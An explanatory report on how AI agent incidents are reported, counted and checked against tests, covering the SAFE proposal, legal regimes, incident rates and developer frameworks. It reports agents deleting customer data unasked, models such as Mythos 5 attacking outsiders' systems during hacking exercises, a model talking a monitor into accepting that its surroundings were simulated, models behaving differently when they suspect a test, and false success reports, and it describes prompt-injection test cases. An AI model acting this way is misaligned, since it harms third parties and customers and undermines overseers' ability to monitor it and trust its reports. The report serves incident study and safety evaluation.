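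SAFE's scope is narrower than it first appears. If the invented firm's agent deletes a customer's files while working on that customer's own machine, the firm would probably have nothing to report under SAFE, because the agent has neither entered an outsider's system nor leaked anything. The PocketOS deletion might not qualify either. In Mitiga's *SAFE Explained*, Brandon James Allen, who leads the company's cyber defence team, argues that the scope should go beyond harm to third parties, because most AI activity takes place inside an organisation's own systems. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent's failed attempts to get past a boundary never make the news.

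The Open Secure AI Alliance does not appear to have adopted SAFE yet. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* listed SAFE as a current request for comments in September, and Mitiga still described it as proposed in late November. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, noted at the launch that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance, although their models had caused the best-known incidents.

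### How NASA's reporting system differs

The drafters modelled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Since the 1970s, pilots and air traffic controllers have used it to report mistakes and near misses, and it has received roughly 2 million reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, doesn't run it. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), from a newsletter on AI agents, compares the two designs:

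| | NASA's system | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the reports | NASA, which has no power to punish the reporter | The alliance itself |
| Identities | NASA removes them and returns the identifying slip to the reporter | Removal is a principle, with no working procedure yet |
| Penalties | The FAA waives them for inadvertent violations reported within ten days | No protection |
| Exceptions | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders | None, since there is no protection to limit |

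According to TinyFish, no reporter's identity has ever leaked. That record would be hard for SAFE to match even with the same procedure, because only a few companies train the most capable agents. A description of an unusual incident may be enough to identify one of them, whereas thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake at the same airport.

Who holds the records matters for a similar reason. The Linux Foundation wants SAFE to operate neutrally, with no vendor in control of its findings, and the draft invites government agencies only as observers. But the alliance's members include direct competitors, so a company submitting records of its worst failures would need to know exactly which staff could read them. An outside custodian with no products to sell would remove that concern.

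The exceptions limit the comparison with aviation in a way the drafters don't discuss. NASA's system is mainly for learning from near misses and small violations, and a pilot who reports an accident gets no waiver. SAFE's main reportable events are break-ins and leaks, which are closer to accidents. Aviation's record is therefore good evidence that people will report near misses when reporting is confidential and protected, but weaker evidence that companies would volunteer the details of a breach.

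### Whether companies will report without protection

SAFE gives companies no safe harbour, so those that report an incident can be penalised or sued based on what they disclose. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights". A victim's lawyer can demand in court the same logs that a company preserves to help others learn. A rational company might therefore record less, investigate by telephone or report only what it can't hide.

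Axios reports that the alliance expects companies to be willing to take part anyway, because cybersecurity already has a culture of sharing information about attacks. Julien Soriano, a vice president at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to join. Ariel Parnes, Mitiga's co-founder, said engineers will shape the discussion in a system built for learning, whereas disclosure rules with a legal deadline encourage companies to share the minimum.

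Neither reply fully answers the objection. Companies that had joined the alliance were the least likely to push back, and it is easier for a company to share details of a criminal's attack than to admit that its own agent broke into someone else's system. Parnes's distinction also fits the draft poorly, because SAFE itself sets a four-day deadline and calls for a public report within a month, which lawyers will certainly read before it goes out.

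SAFE adds less legal risk than TinyFish suggests, because a company that expects a lawsuit usually has to preserve relevant records anyway. The added risk comes mostly from telling the victim, who might otherwise never find out, and from writing down an analysis of what the company did wrong. Companies also disclose some incidents without immunity. OpenAI, for example, apologised to Australia and said that it supports binding rules on reporting. But the ledger's cases lack detail, as would be expected if companies feared liability.

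Lawmakers would probably do the most good with the least harm by barring the use of a confidential report as evidence against the company that filed it, while leaving victims free to sue and to demand the original logs. An aviation-style waiver alone wouldn't be enough, because it restrains only the regulator, and companies may worry more about private lawsuits.

### What the law requires in December 2026

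Four legal regimes set reporting rules for AI developers, and none of them was written specifically for agents:

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authorities |
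| EU code of practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services |
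| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | New York State |

Article 73 covers a "serious incident", which means a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A provider may send an incomplete report first. Before it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month.

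The EU code has more immediate force. The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the voluntary code gives them a way to comply. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The code's third draft asked for the chain of events that led to an incident and a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues objected that the EU had not explained how to conduct such an analysis or what evidence to use, and they wrote their own list to try to fill that gap.

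SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a high threshold for reportable incidents. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls count only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

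**The RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law. Its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's.

California and the EU both protect what companies submit. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its emergency office is to publish a yearly summary without identifying details. EU authorities must keep trade secrets and other confidential information private. These rules give officials evidence they can act on, but the public may learn only that an unnamed developer had an incident of a certain type.

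Most of the incidents in Manifold's ledger probably fall below these thresholds. The break-in at the Australian portal killed nobody and did no catastrophic damage, so SB 53 would be unlikely to cover it, although the EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches might. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) reports that Australia now wants to require AI companies to report rogue-agent incidents to the affected organisation and the country's signals intelligence agency. The government hoped to introduce the legislation by the end of the year. In their voluntary October practices, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask companies to share control incidents and near misses with two US government centres, and favour telling the public as early as feasible. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines control incidents and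 near misses in full.

None of the four regimes applies to the invented firm's coding agent, because the firm is too small and doesn't train its own models, but ordinary data protection law might. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the accidental loss of personal data is a breach. The firm would have to tell its customer without undue delay, and the customer would have 72 hours to notify the regulator unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

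### When more than one system is at fault

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 wrongly assumes that a single system causes each incident through a single event. Harm can also emerge from systems that react to one another. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which pushed prices up without any agreement between the sellers, and a cyberattack in which the attackers divided the work into tasks that each looked innocent to Claude. No single task in that attack would clearly have been reportable.

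The criticism of the draft is persuasive, but some of the examples are less so. Fuel pricing and share trading are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so better guidance on Article 73 wouldn't make those events reportable. The hypothetical case of false data spreading through AI systems that control a power grid fits much better, because the Act treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk. The Act's definition of a serious incident also includes those a system causes "indirectly", which leaves room for a broader reading. Guidance that assumes a single system is at fault could still lead each company to conclude that another's system was responsible, so that none of them would report.

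Fernández Ashman and colleagues also want a route for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents. An outsider may be the only person who notices that two companies' agents are interacting badly, since each company sees only its own logs. A report form can help by including a field for the other systems involved and a reference number shared by linked reports.

### Progress towards a common format

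A company with customers in several countries may have to describe one incident in several forms. In November 2026 NIST published Internal Report 8621 on its May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants. Participants recommended common formats for documenting and reporting incidents and better ways of preserving evidence. They also recognised a conflict that no format will remove: investigators need prompts, outputs and records of tool use, but those records may contain sensitive information, as MeriTalk reports.

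NIST plans to examine what its existing guidance on logs and information sharing must cover for AI incidents, and to set up a community of practitioners to help. It has set no deadlines. An international standard in development, ISO/IEC 25870, covers the narrower question of which data elements a report should contain. Slides from NIST list the systems the project has compared so far, including the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, US and EU reporting rules for medical devices, a US form for unsafe consumer products, the EU AI Act and SB 53.

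Medical device reports may be a better model for agent incident reports than CVE entries. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told IT Brew that CVE entries are a decent but imperfect template for disclosure. Krell objects that a CVE entry describes a flaw somebody can patch, while an agent that uses access it shouldn't have may leave nothing to patch. Medical device reports already have to describe harm whose cause is uncertain and may involve the user, the device and the setting together.

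A common format also doesn't specify who investigates. A bill Senator Edward Markey introduced in September would create a five-member US board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI, with no power to regulate. Such a board could be the independent recipient that SAFE lacks. The invented firm doesn't need to wait for the board, since the firm's reviewer can already receive the confidential version of a report.

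### One incident, two reports

Suppose in November a user asks the firm's agent to free disk space so tests can run. The agent deletes a folder that the customer's invoicing program was using, and staff can't send invoices for about six hours. Engineers suspect that the scaffold shortened a long list of files and cut the entry showing that the folder was in use.

The firm reruns the session on a copy with invented data. The agent deletes the folder in 7 of 20 reruns with the shortened list and in none of 20 with the full list. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but 20 reruns without a deletion are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14% (at 95% confidence). The firm therefore also makes the agent ask before it deletes a folder outside the project.

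The customer agrees to a public report that doesn't name it. The firm publishes the left-hand version within 30 days and gives the right-hand one to its outside reviewer:

| | Public report | Confidential version |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Began and discovered on the same day in November 2026; customer notified within an hour | 9 November, with the time of every command |
| Affected party | One customer | The customer's name and the 14 employees who couldn't work |
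| Events | A user asked the agent to free disk space. It deleted a folder that another program was using. | The user's exact words, the relevant steps of the transcript, and the folder's name and contents |
| System | Version 4 of the agent, with the exact versions of the model and scaffold | The same, plus the system prompt and all changes in the previous 60 days |
| Access | The agent could write to the whole machine. Nobody approved the deletion. | The full list of permissions and the identifier of the account it used |
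| Classification | Agent acted; tool fault (changed from "not yet known" on 18 November); firm's rule crossed; completed; temporary harm; severity 1; found by user | The evidence for each entry, including the agent's written reasoning before the deletion |
| Cause | The scaffold shortened a list of files and hid the fact that the folder was in use. | The code responsible, and two other explanations that engineers tested and rejected |
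| Reruns | 7 deletions in 20 with the shortened list; 0 in 20 with the full list | Transcripts of all 40 |
| Response | Staff restored the folder from a backup. The agent now gets the full list and asks before deleting folders outside the project. | The code changes, and a way around the new check that engineers have not yet fixed |
| Still unknown | Whether the same fault affected other customers. The firm will report by 15 January. | The customers whose logs staff are searching |
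| Evidence | A hash of the sealed evidence file, and the reviewer's name | The file itself |

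## Counting incidents and using them to check tests

The public report on the November deletion explains why one agent deleted one folder. Customers may also want to know how often this happens, and a firm can get that rate badly wrong even if every incident report behind it is accurate.

### What a count needs to become a rate

The firm can turn a count of incidents into a rate by adding a denominator, a fixed definition of the event, a known chance of detection and a stated period.

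The denominator of an incident rate should count only occasions on which the incident could have happened. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a Claude model might have reached the internet, and had found three incidents in which models had broken into outsiders' systems. The company later found a fourth and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, which turned up no others as severe. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 2.1 per 100,000, while four in 481 million is about 2,600 times lower. The rate fell because the denominator grew, not because the models became safer. An initial scan had flagged only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and in most of the rest the model probably could not have reached an outsider's system.

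Measuring deletions per session, as the invented firm does, has a related weakness. If customers start giving the agent jobs twice as long, it will run more commands per session, and deletions per session may rise even though each command is as safe as before. The firm can help readers spot this by publishing the average number of commands per session next to the rate.

Rates, like counts, depend on the unit used. Anthropic's four incidents comprise seven runs, because four separate runs attacked the same target in one incident. Counts and rates for recent periods also have to stay provisional, because incidents can be discovered months later. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August.

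### When the count is zero

Suppose the invented firm's staff find no unrequested deletions in a month with 200,000 sessions. The true rate could still be above zero. If each session has the same small chance p of a deletion, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. That happens when np is about 3, so the bound is 3 ÷ 200,000, or 1.5 per 100,000 sessions. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

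The same rule shows that a test with no incidents establishes little about rare events. If the agent makes no unrequested deletion in all 500 runs of the firm's test, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 500, or 600 per 100,000. That is 120 times the 5 per 100,000 that the firm measured among its customers. The real bound is higher, because the 500 runs repeat only 100 tasks. A firm needs about 300,000 sessions without an unrequested deletion to show that the rate is below 1 per 100,000, and few firms could afford to run that many as a test.

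### Estimating what the firm missed

The bound of 1.5 assumes that staff would have noticed every deletion. If they notice only 30%, it rises to 5 per 100,000.

Suppose staff detect 12 deletions in a month, again with a 30% chance of detecting each one. The estimated true number is 12 ÷ 0.3, or 40, which raises the rate from 6 per 100,000 to 20. The firm has promised to withdraw a version at 10 per 100,000, so it has to state whether the promise refers to the detected or the estimated rate.

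Forty is a rough estimate. Even if the 30% were exact, chance variation in the 12 detected events would allow anything from about 21 to 70. The 30% is itself an estimate, and the firm can obtain it in two ways:

- **Planted events.** Staff add 50 invented deletions to copies of session records and see how many the monitor flags. If it flags 15, the detection rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 44%. That uncertainty alone would put the total between 27 and 63.
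- **Two independent searches.** Suppose the monitor flags 12 deletions and users report 10, of which the monitor had flagged 3. The monitor caught 3 of the 10 that users noticed, which again suggests 30%. But both methods probably find large, obvious deletions more easily than small ones. In that case the true detection rate is lower and the total is higher.

Planted events give a more precise figure here, but staff can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of.

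A single detection rate can also hide a serious weakness in monitoring. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents it had found. Its new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the incident that concerned the company most. In that incident, the monitor accepted Mythos 5's argument that its surroundings were simulated. The firm should therefore plant several kinds of event, including some in which the agent gives a plausible excuse, and publish a detection rate for each.

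Re-finding known incidents is a weaker check. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The team also knew beforehand what those four looked like.

### Publishing a rate when the session count is secret

The invented firm publishes its session count, but a competitor might treat its own count as a trade secret. Publishing the rate without the session count doesn't keep the count secret if the firm also publishes an interval, as a careful firm does, because readers can calculate the count from the rate and interval. For example, a rate of 5 per 100,000 with an interval of 2.4 to 9.2 fits only a count of 10 events, which at that rate means 200,000 sessions.

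The competitor could publish the rate with a broad range for the number of sessions, such as 100,000 to 500,000. A reader can calculate a cautious interval from the low end of that range. For a rate of 5 per 100,000 sessions, the smallest possible count is 5 events, which gives an interval of 1.6 to 11.7 per 100,000. Publishing the exact count as well would reveal the number of sessions, because a reader could divide the count by the rate.

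It could also publish only a rounded-up upper bound, such as "below 10 per 100,000 with 95% confidence". Customers can check that against a limit but can't use it to compare two agents. An index like OpenAI's for Codex use would show only the trend.

With any of these options, readers have to trust a calculation they can't repeat. An outside reviewer should see both numbers and confirm that the rate follows from them, that the sessions fall within the published range, and that the denominator excludes sessions in which the agent could not have deleted anything. Without that last confirmation, the competitor could halve its rate by counting idle sessions.

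### A published case with a denominator

Few public incident reports give a denominator, but the *Incident Report* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2026 does. Agents in a hacking exercise took unauthorised action against real people and projects in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). The AI Incident Database files the episode as one incident, so anyone who counted its entries would see neither the 10 runs nor the total of 122.

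The simplest 95% interval for a share is p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n], which gives 3.3% to 13.1% here. This formula works badly for small counts. With no events it gives an interval from zero to zero, as if the tester were certain. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

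[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 10 of 122 runs, it runs from 4.5% to 14.4%.

This interval is still too narrow because the runs were not independent. AISI found that one agent had left accounts and other material online, which later agents discovered and used. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval would be 3.6% to 17.8%.

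The overall figure also combines seven very different models. AISI gives enough detail to separate them:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised activity | Share (95% Wilson interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (11% to 35%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.5% to 15%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0% to 8%) |

Mythos 5 accounted for more than a third of the runs. If every model had been run the same number of times and kept its own rate, the overall rate would have been 3.4% instead of 8.2%.

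The count is probably close to complete because staff checked every run with automated scans and expert reading after unusual network traffic alerted them. Few firms could review 200,000 sessions this way.

None of these percentages is a rate for agents in ordinary use, as Eurasia Review also warns. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It set a difficult hacking task, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended task to succeed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Almost none of these conditions apply when a customer asks an agent to fix a billing error. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

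### How the rate moved when the conditions changed

Later experiments with Mythos 5 show that the rate depends strongly on the starting conditions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that each began with a summary of failed attempts (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Anthropic ran its own simulated exercises. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic also replayed the British incident from a particular point.

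| Test of Mythos 5 | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's original exercise | Any unauthorised action during the run | 21% |
| AISI's 100 simulated scenarios | Reaching the last stage of an attack on an outsider | 60% |
| Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise | A severely harmful action | About 80% |
| Anthropic's replays of the incident | Starting the attack | 83% |

The original exercise used the broadest definition but produced the lowest share. In its runs, an agent could make progress by permitted means and never reach the point where it might act against outsiders. The simulated scenarios and the replays started after those means had failed. All four figures can be correct, but it would be wrong to report any one of them as "the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks."

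In the simulated scenarios, the other models ranged from 0% to 32%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, not the harm or the limits of the task, so it might go further where the obstacles are smaller.

There is a different reason to doubt Opus 5.5's score of zero. Anthropic's newer models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 did that their conduct was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 32%, stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its rate against real targets could be quite different.

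### A catalogue without a denominator

Most public collections of incidents don't include a count of the runs or sessions the incidents came from. *The Agent Incident Registry*, frozen on 5 September 2026, is one of the most carefully documented. Its compilers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press, and collected 602 candidates. After they merged 115 duplicates, 487 records remained.

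Each event in the registry needs a web page that the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes what happened. The team set aside 52 leads that did not meet this rule. It rated 457 records as high-confidence and the other 30, which rest on secondary reports, as medium-confidence. Meeting the rule shows that a source made a claim, but the claim could still be false.

Each record describes one event or campaign, however many victims it had. Separate fields record who acted, how the event became public, whether anyone suffered realized harm, how independently the system acted, which kind of system was involved and what triggered the event. Harm counts as realized only if a real party suffered consequences. The deletion at Replit qualifies, but the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot doesn't, because researchers showed only that an attack was possible and nobody documented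 harm to a customer.

One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked all 487 records with those labels visible. This check could catch mistakes but could not measure whether two people would independently agree, so the registry reports no agreement figure. The compilers did test how much the harm rate depends on one doubtful field, which records who acted. They flagged 113 records in which it is debatable whether the agent, a person or an attacker acted. Among all records in which the agent acted, 33% involved realized harm. That figure is 32% without the debatable records, and relabelling them in the most extreme ways gives 27% to 42%. The compilers disclose a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents, but outsiders can at least check the quotations.

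The main group contains 336 records in which a system built on generative AI acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm, with a Wilson interval of 20% to 29%. That interval is calculated as if the records were independent, but many come from the same publisher. The compilers therefore also redrew the sample 10,000 times by website, keeping or dropping all of a site's records together, and the interval widened to 15% to 38%.

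Much of the width comes from a single security research site. It supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Excluding them raises the share with realized harm to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources, which supplied half the records, raises it to 40%.

The way events become public largely determines the share, as the full catalogue shows:

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
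|---|---|---|
| Somebody observed an attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A researcher or company disclosed a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

If researchers had published another 100 harmless demonstrations of agents acting, the main group's share would have fallen from 24% to 19% without any change in how agents behave in use. The 24% therefore describes the collection, and a buyer can't use it to estimate how likely an agent is to do harm, or even how likely a failure is to become harmful, because firms have little reason to announce failures they caught in time.

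### Why harm appears to rise with autonomy

In the main group, the share of records with realized harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. The registry's breakdown suggests that this rise may reflect the mix of record types rather than autonomy making agents more harmful. In the table below, "field events" are attacks or attempted attacks in real use, plus failures without an attacker. The remaining records are disclosed weaknesses and demonstrations.

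| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | With realized harm | Field events | Harm among field events | Harm among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval for important steps | 25 | 8% | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

The share of records with harm closely follows the share that are field events. Among field events alone, most records involve harm at every level of autonomy, but the share doesn't rise steadily with autonomy. The compilers also recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every level had the same mix of disclosure types, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. Some of the cells behind those figures hold only one or two records, so they are also inconclusive about whether harm rises with autonomy.

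Researchers may examine assistants more often, which fills that row with harmless demonstrations. The labels could also contribute, because the registry codes the independence a system showed in the event, not what its maker advertises. A demonstration that ends as soon as it succeeds may show less independence than a failure that runs until somebody notices.

Autonomy may still cause harm, since an agent that needs approval before it deletes a folder gives a person a chance to stop it. Measuring that effect requires comparing similar agents on similar tasks and counting the sessions at each level of autonomy. The invented firm could do this by running the same tasks with and without an approval step. Collecting more incidents from news and advisories would not supply the missing session counts.

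### What the InjecAgent test leaves out

The registry can still show which kinds of failure have happened at least once. An evaluator can compare those kinds with the tasks in a test, and this comparison needs no denominator.

The registry's compilers made the comparison with a test of indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. The test, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), pairs each of 17 possible user requests with each of 62 instructions an attacker might plant, for a total of 1,054 cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and the agent fails if it obeys a review that tells it to book an appointment.

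All 1,054 InjecAgent cases therefore involve an attacker. The registry holds 92 failures that didn't involve an attacker, 87 of which caused actual harm. They include destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked the agent to publish. An agent could pass every InjecAgent case and still delete a live database on its own, as the agent at Replit did. Zhan and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 trained to use tools obeyed the attacker in 7% of valid cases, compared with 24% for a version that relied on a prompt. That large improvement in resisting attackers doesn't show whether either version is less likely to delete data unprompted.

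The figure of 92 overstates the gap for agents built on language models. The system didn't act itself in 10 of those records, and another 44 concern physical autonomous systems that don't use generative AI. That leaves 38 comparable failures, 34 of which caused actual harm. The gap remains because the test has no cases of this kind.

The compilers also report that InjecAgent covers only 3 of the registry's 12 kinds of system: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents. This count depends on their judgement about which product would most likely handle each of the 17 requests. All the cases run in one generic scaffold, so a literal count would be 1 of 12. The finding about attackers is firmer because it doesn't depend on a choice like this.

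InjecAgent is designed to test prompt injection, so the omission is not a flaw. But a firm would be wrong to present a good InjecAgent score as proof that its agent is safe.

Anthropic's own incidents revealed a similar gap in its tests, although they could not establish how often its models would misbehave. Its pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic has since added one.

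### Repeating the check with another test

An evaluator can repeat the comparison with any test whose tasks are open to inspection:

1. Choose a fixed version of the test and of the incident collection, and record both dates.
2. Pick two or three fields that apply to both. Trigger and kind of system are a good start.
3. Write the matching rules before looking for gaps, with an example for each unclear case.
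4. Have two people classify a sample of the tasks separately, and publish how often they agree.
5. Count the tasks and the incidents in each category. Also count the distinct situations, since InjecAgent's 1,054 cases contain only 17 user requests.
6. Read the incidents in every category that has no tasks, and decide whether the agent under test could fail in the same way.
7. Publish the rules, the table and the reasons for leaving any gap open.

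The number of incidents in a category shouldn't determine how many new tasks it gets, because the count reflects what people publish. One well-documented failure may justify ten tasks if the harm would be severe.

A newer test shows why the trigger should have its own field. *INFUSE* (2026) criticises InjecAgent for simulating single tool calls, and instead tests agents that work on a command line over many steps. It also labels each planted instruction by the channel through which it arrives, which makes it easier to match tests to incidents. It is more realistic than InjecAgent and covers more routes of attack, but it also tests indirect prompt injection, so it does not cover failures that happen without an attacker.

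Ordinary tasks can fill that gap if the scoring covers side effects. The registry's compilers suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and its means of recovery, without planting any text. An evaluator could give the agent an access token with far too broad a scope, as at PocketOS, or interrupt a task and see what the agent does to the half-finished work.

### Repeating it with a firm's private incidents

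The invented firm's own incidents are a better guide to its tests than the registry, because they come from its own agent and customers. Its codebook already has a field for the trigger. Suppose staff recorded 120 unrequested deletions over a year and compared them with the 100 tasks in the final test:

| Trigger | Incidents in the year | Final tasks that could provoke it | What the firm publishes |
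|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | 66 | 100 | Both figures |
| Tool fault | 41 | 0 | Both figures, and a plan to add 20 tasks with faulty tools |
| Planted instruction | 2 | 0 | The gap, with the incidents merged into the next row |
| None found | 11 | Staff can't tell | A merged count of 13 |

A third of the firm's deletions, including the one in November, came from tool faults, but its test has no task in which a tool fails. The agent could reach the 80% that the firm advertises and still handle tool faults badly. The firm can publish this finding without releasing a transcript or a test task. It merges the last two rows because a count of 2 might identify a customer.

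The engineers then write new tasks that keep the structure of a real failure and replace everything else. For the November deletion, they would need a long list of files, a scaffold that truncates the list, and a folder that another program is using. The failure didn't depend on the customer's file names or invoices, so the engineers can use invented ones. The outside reviewer, who may read the test tasks but not the transcripts, can classify the tasks independently and check the third column.

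The comparison can also expose gaps in the firm's monitoring. If the agent falsely reports success in 5% of test runs but staff have recorded no such event in 200,000 real sessions, the test may be unrealistic, or staff may not be checking for false reports. They can find out by reading a random sample of 300 sessions from customers who allow it. If the true rate were 5%, they should find about 15 false reports, and the chance of finding none would be about one in five million.

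## Publishing decision rules and keeping the framework independent

The invented firm has found that a third of its deletions come from tool faults that its test never triggers. Its customers will want to know how bad the figures have to get before the firm acts, and what it will do then. The firm can answer both questions by publishing a decision rule.

### Turning a principle into a rule

"Humans oversee high-risk actions" is a typical published principle. No event could show that the firm had broken it, because the firm can decide afterwards which actions were high-risk and what counted as oversight. Since the November deletion, the firm's agent has had to ask before it deletes a folder outside the project, which gives staff something to measure. They could replace the principle with this rule:

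| What outsiders need to know | The firm's rule |
|---|---|
| Measurement | The share of folder deletions outside the project for which the log shows that a user approved the exact command before it ran |
| Threshold | Below 99.9% in a calendar month |
| Who decides | The head of engineering, who sends the figures to the outside reviewer the same day |
| What follows | The firm blocks all such deletions within 24 hours, for every customer, until it has fixed the cause |
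| Exceptions | A customer may approve one folder of temporary files in advance. The firm publishes the share of deletions that this covers. |
| Review | Every six months. A changed rule applies only to later months. |

If the agent makes 4,000 such deletions in a month, the firm must act once five of them lack approval. The reviewer's program can count them on the firm's own server without anyone outside the firm seeing a command.

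Even a perfect score would not prove that users were paying attention, since someone who gets forty requests an hour may approve them all without reading them. The firm should also publish how often users refuse requests and how long they typically take to answer.

Chance can also put a version on the wrong side of the limit. The firm's withdrawal limit of 10 deletions per 100,000 sessions allows 20 in a month of 200,000 sessions. A version with a true rate of 8 per 100,000 would exceed that count in about 13% of months, and one with a true rate of 12 would stay within it in about 24%. Using three-month totals cuts those errors to about 4% and 9% but leaves a bad version in use for longer. The firm should choose one period and state it in the rule.

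METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers similar wording for the developers of the most capable models. A model reaches one threshold if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The developer must secure such a model against theft before building it and, before releasing it, check the identity of users who want its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough and that some of the other thresholds lack a clear measurement.

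### What three developers have promised

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published rules for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, with Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from April and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May:

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
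|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a threshold | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | A model has the minimum abilities needed to cause severe harm in a particular way | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| How the company decides that a model has reached it | Its own determination | Tests and expert assessment, with "some level of subjective analysis" | Tests with preset performance levels, then "a holistic judgment" |
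| What follows | A published case that the benefits justify the risks, with outside review if the public version is heavily redacted | Safeguards that bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level | No release until safeguards bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
| Timing | A risk report every three to six months | An assessment before a new frontier model's first outside release, with an exception for low-risk releases | A log of major changes within 30 days, and a yearly assessment of the framework |

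At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. OpenAI describes its process in its *Preparedness Framework*, an older document it still uses alongside the new one. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. At both companies, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough are also responsible for its commercial success.

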